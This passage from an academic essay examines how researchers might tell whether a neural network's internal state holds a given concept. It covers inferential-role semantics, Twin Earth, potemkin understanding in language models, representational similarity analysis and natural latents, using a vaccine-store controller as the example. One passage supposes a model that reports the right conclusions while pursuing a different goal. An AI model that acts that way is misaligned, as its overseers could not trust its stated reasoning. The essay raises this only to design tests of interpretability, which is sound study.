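Block and Harman accept that roles differ from person to person, but think that similar roles are good enough. Block compares this with degrees of belief. If someone is 99% sure of each of 100 independent claims, she should be only about 37% sure that all of them are true (0.99¹⁰⁰). If we treated belief as all-or-nothing, we would have to say that she believes each claim but not all of them together, which looks like a contradiction. Allowing degrees removes the puzzle. Likewise, if similarity of meaning comes in degrees, the woman who changed her mind about Bernini rejected something very similar to what she used to accept.

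Block concedes that nobody has said along what dimensions inferential roles are similar. Fodor and Lepore object that the idea assumes what it was supposed to explain. To measure how similar two people's roles are, we would list the inferences both make. But two inferences are the same only if they contain the same concepts, so we would already need to know which concepts the two people share. The problem is worse with a network, because researchers must already have matched part of it to DOOR before they can say that the controller and the engineer both infer "the store is cold enough" from "the door has been shut".

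David Lewis was more definite. He proposed that a state can fill a role by fitting most of it, so if three inferences define a concept, any two are enough. For the small role above, this might mean any three of the four inferences. But LOW READING fits three, because the working thermometer at 5 °C is a ground for it and both conclusions normally follow from it. Block warns that Lewis's proposal makes it more likely that several things will fit one definition, and here it lets in the concept researchers most need to exclude. They could require all four inferences, or give extra weight to the one about the broken thermometer, but they would choose that weight because they already knew which difference mattered.

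### Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that two thinkers' concepts could differ even if they had exactly the same inferential roles. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is a chemical called XYZ instead of H₂O. Sally on Earth and her twin on Twin Earth both call the liquid "water" and make all the same inferences with the word. But when Sally thinks that water is greenish, her thought is about H₂O, while her twin's is about XYZ, so inferential role doesn't settle what their thoughts refer to.

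The same thing can happen with networks. Suppose an engineer installs identical copies of the controller in the vaccine store and in a wine cellar, and the sensors in both places happen to send the same numbers. The two copies have the same activations and make the same inferences. But the direction in one copy represents the temperature of the vaccine store, while the same direction in the other represents the temperature of the cellar. Researchers could not tell which was which by examining only the networks' internals.

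Many philosophers have responded with two-factor theories, in which meaning has an internal part, the inferential role, and an external part, what the thought refers to. The external part distinguishes Sally's thoughts from her twin's, and the internal part distinguishes SUPERMAN from CLARK KENT, which refer to the same man. On this view, the label COLD ENOUGH would be right only if the direction had the right role and stood for the temperature of the right store.

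Fodor and Lepore ask what holds inferential role and truth conditions together, and why a sentence couldn't have the inferential role of "water is greenish" but be true if and only if 3 is a prime number. Block answers that nothing in his theory forbids this, and that anyone who believes in both roles and truth conditions faces the same question. Toribio (1997), in *Twin Pleas*, thinks it is a mistake to separate the two, because much of what people do depends on their interaction with the world, so reference and role can't be wholly independent.

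A wiring mistake could change one part without changing the other. Suppose an electrician connects the vaccine store's controller to the thermometer in the wine cellar. Some people would say that the direction now stands for the cellar's temperature, and others that it still stands for the store's, but very inaccurately. Under a two-factor theory, researchers should check both parts, but they still need a theory of reference to settle this case.

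Harman prefers a single role that extends into the world, so that drinking water and seeing it are part of the role of WATER. This makes the difference between H₂O and XYZ part of the role. It also means that Sally could be ignorant of part of what she means, since she may know nothing about chemistry.

Two-factor theories don't escape holism either, at least for the internal part. Block imagines twins who grow up in different communities, one where "grug" means beer and one where it means whiskey. At ten the twins know so little about grug that they are internally identical. By twelve they have learned what most teenagers know, including which drink grug is, and the internal parts of their concepts now plausibly differ. If so, ordinary information was enough to change them.

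Language models make the question of reference more pressing, because many of them have learned mostly from text. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that text is enough for much of meaning. People understand "postage stamp" without having considered every possible stamp, and a country could issue stamps made of glass or sell them entirely online. Piantadosi and Hill think this understanding comes from the concept's relations to paying, letters and delivery, and that a model can learn these relations from text. They treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role. They also hold that researchers cannot tell which meanings a model has from its design or training data, and must look at how its internal states relate to one another.

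*Meaning without reference* relies partly on evidence that the distances between a model's activations resemble people's judgements of similarity. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that conceptual role, in the traditional philosophical sense, also requires sensitivity to inferences and to how concepts combine. It adds that a speaker may not need direct contact with a thing to refer to it, since people often refer to things through their community's usage. A language model might pick up reference in the same way. Reference is necessary at least for goals, because a system whose goal involves a concept with the right relations to VACCINE and SPOILED, but which refers to the wrong building, will let the vaccines spoil.

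### Testing a network with questions

The obvious way to test for an inferential role is to ask. The vaccine store's controller takes in only numbers and can't answer questions, so suppose that the owner replaces it with a language model that reads the same sensors. Researchers can write a battery of questions about the grounds for COLD ENOUGH, its consequences and its applications. The useful questions are those that COLD ENOUGH and LOW READING answer differently:

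| Kind of question | Question | Answer for COLD ENOUGH | Answer for LOW READING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | The thermometer has stuck at 12 °C, but all other evidence puts the store at 4 °C. Is the store cold enough? | Yes | No |
| Consequences | The store has been cold enough all day. Would a second, accurate thermometer have read 8 °C or less all day? | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Applications | Describe an hour when the store was too warm but the thermometer read 5 °C. | Any hour when it was warm and the thermometer had stuck | There is no such hour |

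Researchers can score the answers by how often the model agrees with the engineer and by how coherent its answers are with one another. If a model used LOW READING throughout, its answers would be coherent but would still disagree with hers. A model that agreed with her on two questions and contradicted itself on the third might have no settled concept to compare with hers.

Having a concept at all requires some coherence. In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior invented the word "tonk", with two rules: from any p, infer "p tonk q", and from "p tonk q", infer q. Anyone who followed both rules could go from "the store is at 5 °C" to "the store is at 5 °C tonk the store is on fire", and from there to "the store is on fire". The usual reply to Prior is that these rules give "tonk" no meaning, because they clash with the rules for all the other words.

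### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why a short set of questions can show that a person understands a concept but may not show that a language model does. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks each example or definition as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct function is f*. People misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get haikus wrong in the same way every time. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out every human misunderstanding. They call these questions a keystone, defined as a minimal set S such that any human interpretation that agrees with f* on all of S agrees with f* everywhere.

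Any finite sample fits a huge number of extensions, but teachers can still test understanding with a few keystone questions because their students' mistakes come from a short list. Nobody has such a list for language models, so a model could answer every keystone question correctly and still have the wrong interpretation. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding. In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a verse that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that it didn't rhyme.

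"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The initial test of understanding was to define the concept, which the models did correctly 94.2% of the time. The models then had to say whether something was an instance of the concept, produce an instance that met extra constraints, and edit a text so that it became or stopped being an instance. Experts, the researchers and automatic checkers supplied 3,159 labels.

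Models that had defined a concept correctly still got about 28% of the classification questions wrong, where guessing would get 50% wrong. They failed 40% of the generation tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. The published rate for classification is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the error rate so that 1 would mean guessing. Results varied widely. Gemini 2.0 failed every generation task in game theory, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed every one on psychological biases. Some failures may have had little to do with the concept, since the tasks added constraints such as writing a payoff table in which no number appeared twice.

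They also tested coherence directly by asking each model for an instance or a non-instance of a concept, then asking it in a separate conversation whether its answer was an instance. On average the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time, with rates from under 2% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o.

A second automated test had the models write new questions about a concept, answer them and grade their own answers. The models' grades differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model might also approve its own wrong answers. But that assumes every disagreement comes from misunderstanding a concept, when some could come from careless slips or badly written questions.

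### Replies and later results

*Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that Mancoridis and colleagues never gave their tasks to people. This weakens the claim that no human would show the same pattern of answers, for which they offer only examples of mistakes they think people wouldn't make. The post still guesses that people who could define these concepts would do better than the models. It also halves all the published error rates, which is right only for classification, because the study had not doubled the rates for generation and editing.

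Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated the point about memorising by trying a stricter keystone, in which a model had to define the concept and also classify several examples correctly. Models that passed it did only modestly better on ten further questions.

Later work on other tasks has found the same kind of gap. *KLEAR* (2026), a set of Korean test questions, compares questions that need the same knowledge but make it progressively harder to apply. For three Korean models, the share of errors caused by failing to apply knowledge rose from 37.3% at the easiest level to 76.9% at the hardest, while the share caused by missing knowledge fell from 41.8% to 14.3%.

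Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, asked language models what characters in short stories know and what they will do. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, identified the characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour only 28.9% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. When the researchers reminded it of the character's mental state, it predicted behaviour correctly 63.2% of the time. A poor test score can therefore reflect how researchers asked the questions as well as what the model can do. However, the reminder may have supplied some of what the model lacked, and Saxena and colleagues say the improvement doesn't prove that the model had the knowledge all along.

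In the largest follow-up on coherence, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) ran 12 kinds of test on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, covering 491 concepts. In each test, a model produced something with a stated property and then judged whether its output had that property. They scored agreement as (C − p) / (1 − p), where C is the share of cases in which the model agreed with itself and p is the share expected from guessing, so 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect agreement. The average score was 0.89 when models had to produce a valid example and 0.67 when they had to produce an invalid one.

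The mean of those two scores is 0.78, the same as the older models scored on this scale in the 2025 study. The concepts were different, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the newer models are more coherent on this task.

Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared coherence with correctness, using a collection of medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. The more coherent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for the models' scores on a medical exam. They estimated that a rise of 0.2 in coherence goes with about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake. This pattern held between models, but a single model did not make the most mistakes on the concepts it used most coherently.

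The evidence covers only ten models, and much of the effect depends on one test, which measures whether a model accepts its own incomplete reasoning. A model that tends to say yes to everything would also look coherent on some of the tests. Still, the result fits what we should expect from a system that used LOW READING everywhere, which would never contradict itself but would make the same mistake whenever the thermometer stuck.

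### From the answers to the state inside

Suppose the vaccine store's new model answers every question in the battery as the engineer would. This is good evidence that the model as a whole can use COLD ENOUGH, but much weaker evidence that the direction the researchers labelled stands for that concept, because the answers come from the whole network. The direction might stand for LOW READING while the answers depend on something else.

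A model may have no single state that corresponds to a concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Daniel Dennett's example of a chess computer that plays as if it thinks it should get its queen out early. Attributing that thought to the computer is a sensible way to predict its moves, but its programmers know that nothing inside it represents the thought. A model could similarly answer as if it had the concept COLD ENOUGH by combining many smaller rules, none of which corresponds to the concept.

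The state that produces a model's explanations may also differ from the one that guides its actions. Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4 claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, yet correctly explained how to compare decimals when asked. Zhang argues that models use separate internal pathways to explain a procedure and to carry it out. The evidence for these pathways comes partly from two-dimensional maps of activations, which Zhang admits may miss some of the structure, but the behaviour alone shows that a good explanation doesn't guarantee a matching action.

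This matters most for goals. A language model trained on a great deal of text about what people conclude from "the store is cold enough" could report those conclusions accurately while running the compressor to keep the reading low, much as people understand "Boche" without drawing the inferences it invites. To test whether the labelled direction has the role of COLD ENOUGH, researchers would have to change the activation along it, ask the questions again, and see whether the answers and the compressor's operation change together.

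## Structural matching: comparing whole systems of concepts

To compare two people's inferences, we must already know which of their concepts match, and with a network we know even less. We could avoid this problem by comparing whole systems of concepts at once. On this proposal, a concept's identity is determined by its place among the others. COLD, for example, is more similar to COOL than to HOT. Two systems share their concepts if they have the same pattern of similarities, and we can compare these patterns without knowing what any concept in them stands for.

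### The dispute over state spaces

The philosopher Paul Churchland made this proposal for neural networks. He held that activations have similar meanings if they lie close together in a space with one dimension for each number in the layer. Fodor and Lepore describe one of his examples, a space of faces in which faces that look alike to people lie near one another. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, say the view explains why different people largely agree on how similar two things are.

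Fodor and Lepore objected in 1992 that we can compare positions in two spaces only if the spaces have the same dimensions. Suppose one controller for the vaccine store has a layer of 3 numbers and another has a layer of 50. The numbers in the first layer may not correspond to any in the second. To pair them up, we would already have to know which ones mean the same. Fodor and Lepore see the same circularity in comparing inferential roles.

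Laakso and Cottrell answered that we can ignore the dimensions and look only at the distances between points. On their view, activations in two networks represent the same thing if each has the same distances to the other activations in its own network. They tested this with 627 colour samples, which small networks learned to sort into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They presented the samples in four numerical codes, which they likened to the sense organs of different species:

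- 12 numbers between 0 and 1, giving the light's intensity at different wavelengths
- the same intensities as 96 binary digits
- the same intensities as 12 bell-shaped bumps, each spread over five numbers
- the sample's place in the list, as three digits (the list was in order of colour, so this carried some information)

For each code, they trained five networks from different random starting points, each with a middle layer of three numbers. They calculated the distance between the middle-layer activations for every pair of samples, and correlated one network's distances with another's. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two patterns of distances were the same apart from overall size.

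Networks with the same code had correlations above 0.87. Networks with different codes had correlations above 0.8 if both codes described the intensities, and somewhat lower correlations if either code used the position in the list. In a second experiment, networks with 3 to 10 numbers in the middle layer had an average correlation of 0.934 with one another, so the size of that layer made little difference. But the correlation between networks that learned from intensities and networks that learned from list positions fell to about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attributed to shorter training.

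Part of the agreement between codes came from the inputs, because the distances between raw inputs were already similar in the three intensity codes. But the networks did more than copy their inputs. In the second experiment, the middle-layer distances of the networks that learned from intensities had a correlation of only 0.232 with the input distances. A bigger reservation is that every network learned the same five labels, and networks that put the reds together and far from the blues will tend to match each other. The experiment therefore suggests that learners who agree on categories will have similar structures, but not that learners in general will.

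Churchland called this a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore. They replied that the method handles differences in the number of neurons, while their question was about differences in what the dimensions mean. Suppose I compare things only by hardness, colour and weight, while you also compare them by animacy and think rocks are more animate than turtles. Our concepts of ROCK could agree on every dimension we share, but Fodor and Lepore doubt that they would be similar.

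This argument works against Churchland's suggestion that we can fit a smaller space inside a larger one. It is weaker against comparing distances, because if you think rocks are animate, your ROCK will be nearer to your ANIMAL than my ROCK is to my ANIMAL. But their more general point still holds, that nobody has shown that activations with similar distances must have similar meanings.

### Correlating two tables of distances

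Neuroscientists have a related problem, since they can't say which brain cell corresponds to which unit of a computer model. Their best-known answer, which *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) introduced, has four steps:

1. Choose a set of inputs and present them to both systems.
2. Record each system's response to each input.
3. For each system, make a table of how different its responses to every pair of inputs are. With n inputs there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. MRC CBU's *We can connect the branches of systems neuroscience*, from a brain research unit in Cambridge, calls this a representational dissimilarity matrix.
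4. Correlate the two tables.

Suppose the vaccine store's network has activations (3, 0, 3) at night, when the store is at 4 °C; (3, 1, 2) in the morning, at 5 °C; (2, 3, 0) in the evening, at 9 °C; and (1, 4, −1) in the afternoon, at 11 °C. The distance between two activations is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates, so for morning and afternoon it is √(2² + 3² + 3²) ≈ 4.7. The engineer rates how different each pair of moments is for her purposes, from 0 to 10.

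| Pair of moments | Distance in the network | Engineer's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Night and morning | 1.4 | 1 |
| Night and evening | 4.4 | 7 |
| Night and afternoon | 6.0 | 9 |
| Morning and evening | 3.0 | 6 |
| Morning and afternoon | 4.7 | 8 |
| Evening and afternoon | 1.7 | 2 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.96. But the thermometer was working at all four moments, so the engineer's ratings would have been the same if she had cared only about the reading.

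Suppose we add a fifth moment, when the store is at 11 °C but the thermometer is stuck at 5 °C. The network's activation is the same as in the morning, while the engineer rates this moment exactly as she rated the afternoon. The correlation over all ten pairs falls to 0.10. One well-chosen moment exposes the mismatch here, but among thousands of ordinary moments it would hardly change the correlation.

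Many other measures compare two systems in this way, and The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* says there are far too many. The usual measure in machine learning is centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that a high score can lead researchers to wrongly infer that two systems work the same way. They think this could explain why comparisons between image networks and the visual systems of primates have given contradictory results.

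### Six ways to match three concepts

Representational similarity analysis pairs the rows of the two tables by input, so it assumes that both systems received the same inputs. A stricter test of the structural proposal would drop this pairing and match concepts using only the distances within each system.

Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, wrote a program that matches one person's concepts to another's using only the distances between concepts within each person's system. It starts by treating every possible pairing as about equally plausible. It then strengthens a pairing when the two concepts have similar distances to other concepts it is already starting to pair, and weakens it when a rival pairing grows stronger.

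They made artificial systems by placing points at random, then copied each system and shifted the copied points slightly at random. When the shifts had a standard deviation of 0.3%, the program matched every concept correctly in fewer than half of the three-concept systems, but in 74% of the five-concept systems and 92% of the fifteen-concept ones. Larger systems are easier to match because each concept can be identified by its distances to more concepts. This is a good answer to the claim that we must know which concepts two people share before we can compare them. However, the shifts were tiny, and every concept had a correct partner because the second system was a copy of the first.

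With shifts of 0.6%, the program matched all three concepts in only 23% of the smallest systems. Guessing would succeed in 1 case out of 6. In some systems no program could do better than guessing. Suppose the engineer's concepts DOOR, RAIN and NIGHT are all at distance 1 from one another, and that a network has three directions, u, v and w, which are also all at distance 1 from one another. There are six ways to match them:

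| | DOOR | RAIN | NIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u | v | w |
| 2 | u | w | v |
| 3 | v | u | w |
| 4 | v | w | u |
| 5 | w | u | v |
| 6 | w | v | u |

All six preserve every distance, so structure can't show which direction is which. Systems whose concepts aren't all equally far apart can have the same problem. If FREEZING, COLD, WARM and HOT are evenly spaced along a line, reversing their order leaves every distance unchanged. Researchers who relied on distances alone could mistake a system trying to cool a room for one trying to heat it.

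Perfect symmetry is probably rare in large systems, but near-symmetry is a more serious problem. If two concepts are a distance d apart, swapping them changes either one's distance to any third concept by at most d. COLD ENOUGH and LOW READING apply to almost the same moments, so they probably lie very close together in any space that reflects how the store usually behaves. Swapping them would make less difference than ordinary measurement error. Structural matching is therefore weakest for the pairs of concepts that are hardest to tell apart in other ways.

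Information from outside the system helps a great deal. In the example with DOOR, RAIN and NIGHT, knowing that u is DOOR leaves two possible matchings, and knowing that v is RAIN leaves one. Goldstone and Rogosky found that giving their program one correct pair also helped it match other concepts. Without a hint, the program matched 31% of the concepts correctly in fifteen-concept systems with 0.6% shifts. One correct pair would have raised this to 35.6% at most if it had helped only with that pair, but the actual improvement was much larger. They conclude that a concept's relations to other concepts and its links to the world both contribute to its meaning. But using a hint means giving up the claim that structure is enough, because the hint has to come from outside the structure, such as from a shared label or a shared input.

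### Whether good learners converge

Matching would be easier if all good learners ended up with the same structure. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on very different data are converging on one shared representation of reality. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) summarises part of their evidence, which is that if an image network gives two pictures similar activations, a language model tends to give the pictures' captions similar activations too. Huh and colleagues also found that this agreement increased with network size.

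Later work has cast doubt on some of this. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that the usual similarity scores can rise just because networks have more layers or more numbers in each layer. They corrected for this with a permutation test, which shuffles the pairing between the two networks' inputs to measure the score expected by chance. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall pattern disappeared, but the networks still agreed on which items lie closest to which. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains that networks increasingly agree on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. Agreement about neighbours would not help much with the vaccine store, because LOW READING is likely to be a near neighbour of COLD ENOUGH in any system that has both concepts.

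*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Models with random parameters had an average CKA score of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained models. Much of the similarity between language models may therefore come from their shared design. The study keeps the hypothesis but limits it to how models represent their inputs, because the same models differed in how they reasoned.

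*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that two networks trained separately on different kinds of data, such as pictures and text, will learn the same representation up to a rotation if both kinds of data depict the same world and the training examples relate the same states of that world. In its experiments, a text network with 109 million parameters reached an alignment score of 0.184 with image networks, compared with 0.154 for a language model with 72 billion. The smaller network was trained on text that accompanied images on the web, which suggests that the choice of training data can matter more than size.

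*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) goes further, because it compares how activations affect what models do. For each word, the researchers found the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, mapped directions from one model to another. When they rotated a word's direction from a text-only model and added it to a second model's activations for part of an image, the second model reported the corresponding object there. This is strong evidence that the two structures match. But the researchers fitted the rotation using words that both models already shared, which is outside help that the three-concept example lacks.

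All these studies compare networks with other networks, which may converge with one another without converging with us. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares networks with human concepts, using HowNet, a database in which experts have broken concepts down into basic units of meaning. The researchers split the networks' activations into reliably distinguishable components. A few components each matched one human unit, but more often several components from different layers together made up one unit. A program that pairs concepts one to one, like Goldstone and Rogosky's, would miss these many-to-one matches.

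### Natural latents

Evidence of convergence doesn't guarantee that any particular concept will carry over. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem about when a concept is guaranteed to do so. They consider two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same world. A latent is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain observations. Suppose the vaccine store has two thermometers, one by the door and one at the back, with readings X₁ and X₂. The temperature of the store is a latent that explains why the readings agree.

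Call Alice's model Mᴬ and her latent Λᴬ, and Bob's Mᴮ and Λᴮ. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- **Agreement on observables.** Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of readings: P[X₁, X₂ | Mᴬ] = P[X₁, X₂ | Mᴮ].
- **Mediation.** In each model, the two readings are independent given the latent: P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] × P[X₂ | Λ]. Once we know the temperature, one reading gives us no further information about the other.

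Alice wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers. The theorem is that she can be sure of this if and only if her latent also meets a third condition, redundancy, which means that each reading alone determines it (Λᴬ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)). Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy a natural latent.

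Suppose Alice's latent is redundant, so that both readings reveal its value. Bob's latent accounts for everything the readings have in common, so it must determine hers. Now suppose instead that Bob's latent is guaranteed to determine Alice's. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because once we know X₁, learning it again tells us nothing more about X₂. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁, and by the same argument a function of X₂.

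Exact natural latents are uncommon, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. They measure errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If mediation holds to within ε₁ bits and redundancy to within ε₂, then Bob's latent determines Alice's to within ε₁ + 2ε₂.

In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same again. The second batch predicts the first result to within 0.058 bits, so the coin's bias determines the first result to within about 0.12 bits. Another of their examples is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any fairly large portion of the gas gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and portions far apart are nearly independent once we know the temperature.

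This is encouraging for the vaccine store. COLD ENOUGH isn't a natural latent, because the readings are still related when we know only that the store is at or below 8 °C (if one is 3 °C, the other probably is too). But each reading nearly determines whether the store is cold enough, and any latent that satisfies mediation must determine anything that each reading determines on its own. If the network has such a latent, someone who knew its value could nearly always work out whether the store was cold enough.

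A real network may not meet the conditions, though. The original controller has only one thermometer, and neither its door sensor nor its weather forecast determines the temperature, so its inputs don't meet the redundancy condition. A second thermometer would help meet it.

The engineer and the network may also assign different probabilities to the same observations. She knows that thermometers stick, while a network trained on records without a failure might give almost no probability to simultaneous readings of 5 °C and 11 °C. The approximate theorem allows errors in mediation and redundancy but still assumes that the two reasoners make the same predictions. A network that learned only to run a compressor also doesn't need a probabilistic model of its sensors.

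Even if the conditions hold, the theorem shows only that a translation exists. The translation may be very complicated, and Wentworth and Lorell accept that the reasoners would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

If COLD ENOUGH and LOW READING differ at 1 moment in 100,000, someone who knows one has less than 0.0002 bits of uncertainty about the other. That is hundreds of times smaller than the error in the coin example, so the two concepts would count as translations of each other under an approximate guarantee that allows that much error.

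### When a network contains a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a criterion that compares a network's activations with the world instead of with another mind. In the vaccine store, let w be the complete state of the store at some moment. The sensors turn w into an input, α(w), and the network's early layers turn that input into an activation, f₁(α(w)). Let g be a simple function of the activation, such as a probe, and let φ be a simple function of the store itself, such as whether it is at or below 8 °C. The layer contains a world model if

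φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))) for every w.

Reading the activation must give the same answer as inspecting the store. Both functions must be simple, because otherwise we could define φ as whatever the right-hand side produces, and every network would pass. This criterion avoids the relabelling problem because φ specifies which condition of the store each reading of the activation should correspond to.

The equation also distinguishes the two concepts in principle. When the thermometer sticks in a warm store, a network that relies on it satisfies the equation if φ is LOW READING and violates it if φ is COLD ENOUGH. In practice, Li and colleagues ask only for a good approximation, because few networks compute anything perfectly. An approximation that failed at one moment in 100,000 would still count as very good.

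They add further conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model counts as learned only if no equally simple function could read it straight from the input. In the vaccine store, a network that merely copies its thermometer would fail this test. Researchers can check by training the same kind of probe on the raw sensor readings. If that probe does just as well, the network may have done nothing to work out the real temperature.

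The same worry applies to text. Li and colleagues point out that statistics about which words occur together contain rough linear maps of geography and social relations. Two language models could therefore have similar structures because the text they were trained on already had that structure.

A world model is emergent only if no simple function could recover it from the output either. This criterion is suited to finding out whether networks learn more than their task requires, but it is a poor guide to goals. The vaccine store's compressor runs hard when the store is too warm and stops when it is cold enough, so COLD ENOUGH can be read almost directly from the output. The concept that matters most would therefore not count as emergent.

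A separate condition is that the world model must affect the output. Fixing the value of the "sentiment neuron" at 0, for example, produced text that people judged negative, and fixing it at 1 produced positive text.

Nobody can write φ as a formula for a concept such as sentiment, so in practice researchers take its values from human labellers. The result depends on whose labels they use and how closely those people's concepts agree.

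## How much people's own concepts differ

Researchers who test a network against human labels have to decide how much agreement to require. A network that agrees with the engineer about the vaccine store 90% of the time might have the wrong concept, or it might agree with her as closely as any colleague does. To tell which, we need to know how often people agree with one another, and with themselves when asked the same question twice.

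### Finches, penguins and presidents

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tried to count how many versions of a common concept exist in a population. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Half judged ten animals and half judged ten American politicians. Each person had one target, such as FINCH, and saw all 36 pairs of the other nine items. For each pair, they answered a question such as "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" They saw every pair twice, and each time guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

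People gave the same answer both times for 88% of the pairs, so they weren't answering at random. Agreement between different people averaged 50%, and ranged from 33% to 62% depending on the concept. The 33% can't be a plain rate of matching answers, because if a share p of people choose one of two options, two random people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below 50%. Marti and colleagues' interpretation that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree therefore doesn't follow from the 50% average. If the measure was corrected for guessing, so that 0% means no better than chance, an average of 50% would mean that people's answers matched 75% of the time, which is still well below 88%.

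Their estimate of how many versions exist doesn't depend on the 50% figure. They grouped people who gave similar answers, using a statistical model called a Chinese restaurant process. In this model, people enter a restaurant one at a time and choose a table, and each table represents a group. If six people are at one table and three at another, the tenth person joins the larger table with probability 6/10, joins the smaller one with probability 3/10, and starts a new table with probability 1/10. These starting probabilities favour a few large groups. The model then adjusts them according to how well each person's answers fit each table, taking into account that even one person's answers match only 88% of the time.

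The model sorted up to 100 people per concept into 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. Marti and colleagues then estimated how many groups they had missed, using a method that ecologists use to count species. If many species appear only once in a sample, the sample has probably missed others. A simple version of the estimate is S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2f₂), where S is the number of groups found among n people, f₁ is the number of groups with one member and f₂ is the number with two. If 90 people fall into 10 groups, including four with one member and two with two members, the estimate is 10 + (89/90) × 16/4, or about 14. Using a refined version of this formula, they concluded that even common concepts have at least ten to thirty variants. The chance that two random people fell into the same group was 14% to 70% for animals and 13% to 33% for politicians.

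The participants guessed that about two thirds of other people would agree with them, almost regardless of how many did, and most thought they were in the majority even when nearly everyone else had answered differently. So an engineer who labels the vaccine records alone will probably assume that her colleagues would have chosen the same labels.

In a second experiment, 1,000 new participants answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is a finch smart?" The same analysis gave 6 to 11 groups for each animal and 6 to 16 for each politician, so the result didn't depend on the similarity task. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that people who disagree about this might have different concepts of GRACEFUL rather than of SEAL.

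Similarity judgements have a related weakness. A penguin is more like a whale than a finch in how it swims, but more like a finch in its ancestry. Two people who know the same facts and agree on which birds are penguins could answer differently because one thought of swimming and the other of ancestry. The experiments show that people organise what they know about penguins differently, but they are weak evidence that people disagree about which animals are penguins.

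### Borderline cases and personal definitions

In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked thirty students whether the first item in each of 540 pairs, such as apple and fruit, belonged to the second, and asked them again in another session. The students agreed that chairs are furniture and that cucumbers aren't. They disagreed about items in between, such as bookends, and often changed their own answers from one session to the next. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that everyday categories have no clear boundaries. So a network that disagrees with the engineer about bookends is doing what another person might do, but one that disagrees with her about chairs is not.

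In *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, Durstewitz and Buehler (2026) asked 125 adults to define nine nouns, including "plant", "jacket" and "chess", in 100 to 150 characters each. They used a language model to turn each definition into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. Their measure of sharedness is the average of (1 + s)/2 over every pair of people's definitions of the same word, where s is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. Identical definitions would score 1.

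Sharedness ranged from 0.787 for "plant" to 0.847 for "jacket". Even unrelated concepts score high on this scale. On average, a definition of "rose" and one of "jacket" score 0.665, while a definition of "rose" and one of "flower" score 0.798. So two people's definitions of "plant" are typically less alike than one person's definition of "rose" and another's of "flower". This comparison is rough, because embeddings may separate some topics more finely than others.

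Durstewitz and Buehler also measured idiosyncrasy, the share of the variation between pairs that arises because some people's definitions are unlike everyone else's. It ranged from 64.6% for "game" to 72.5% for "jacket". They take this as evidence that people have stable personal understandings of concepts. But each person defined each word only once, so some of the variation could come from how people happened to word their definitions.

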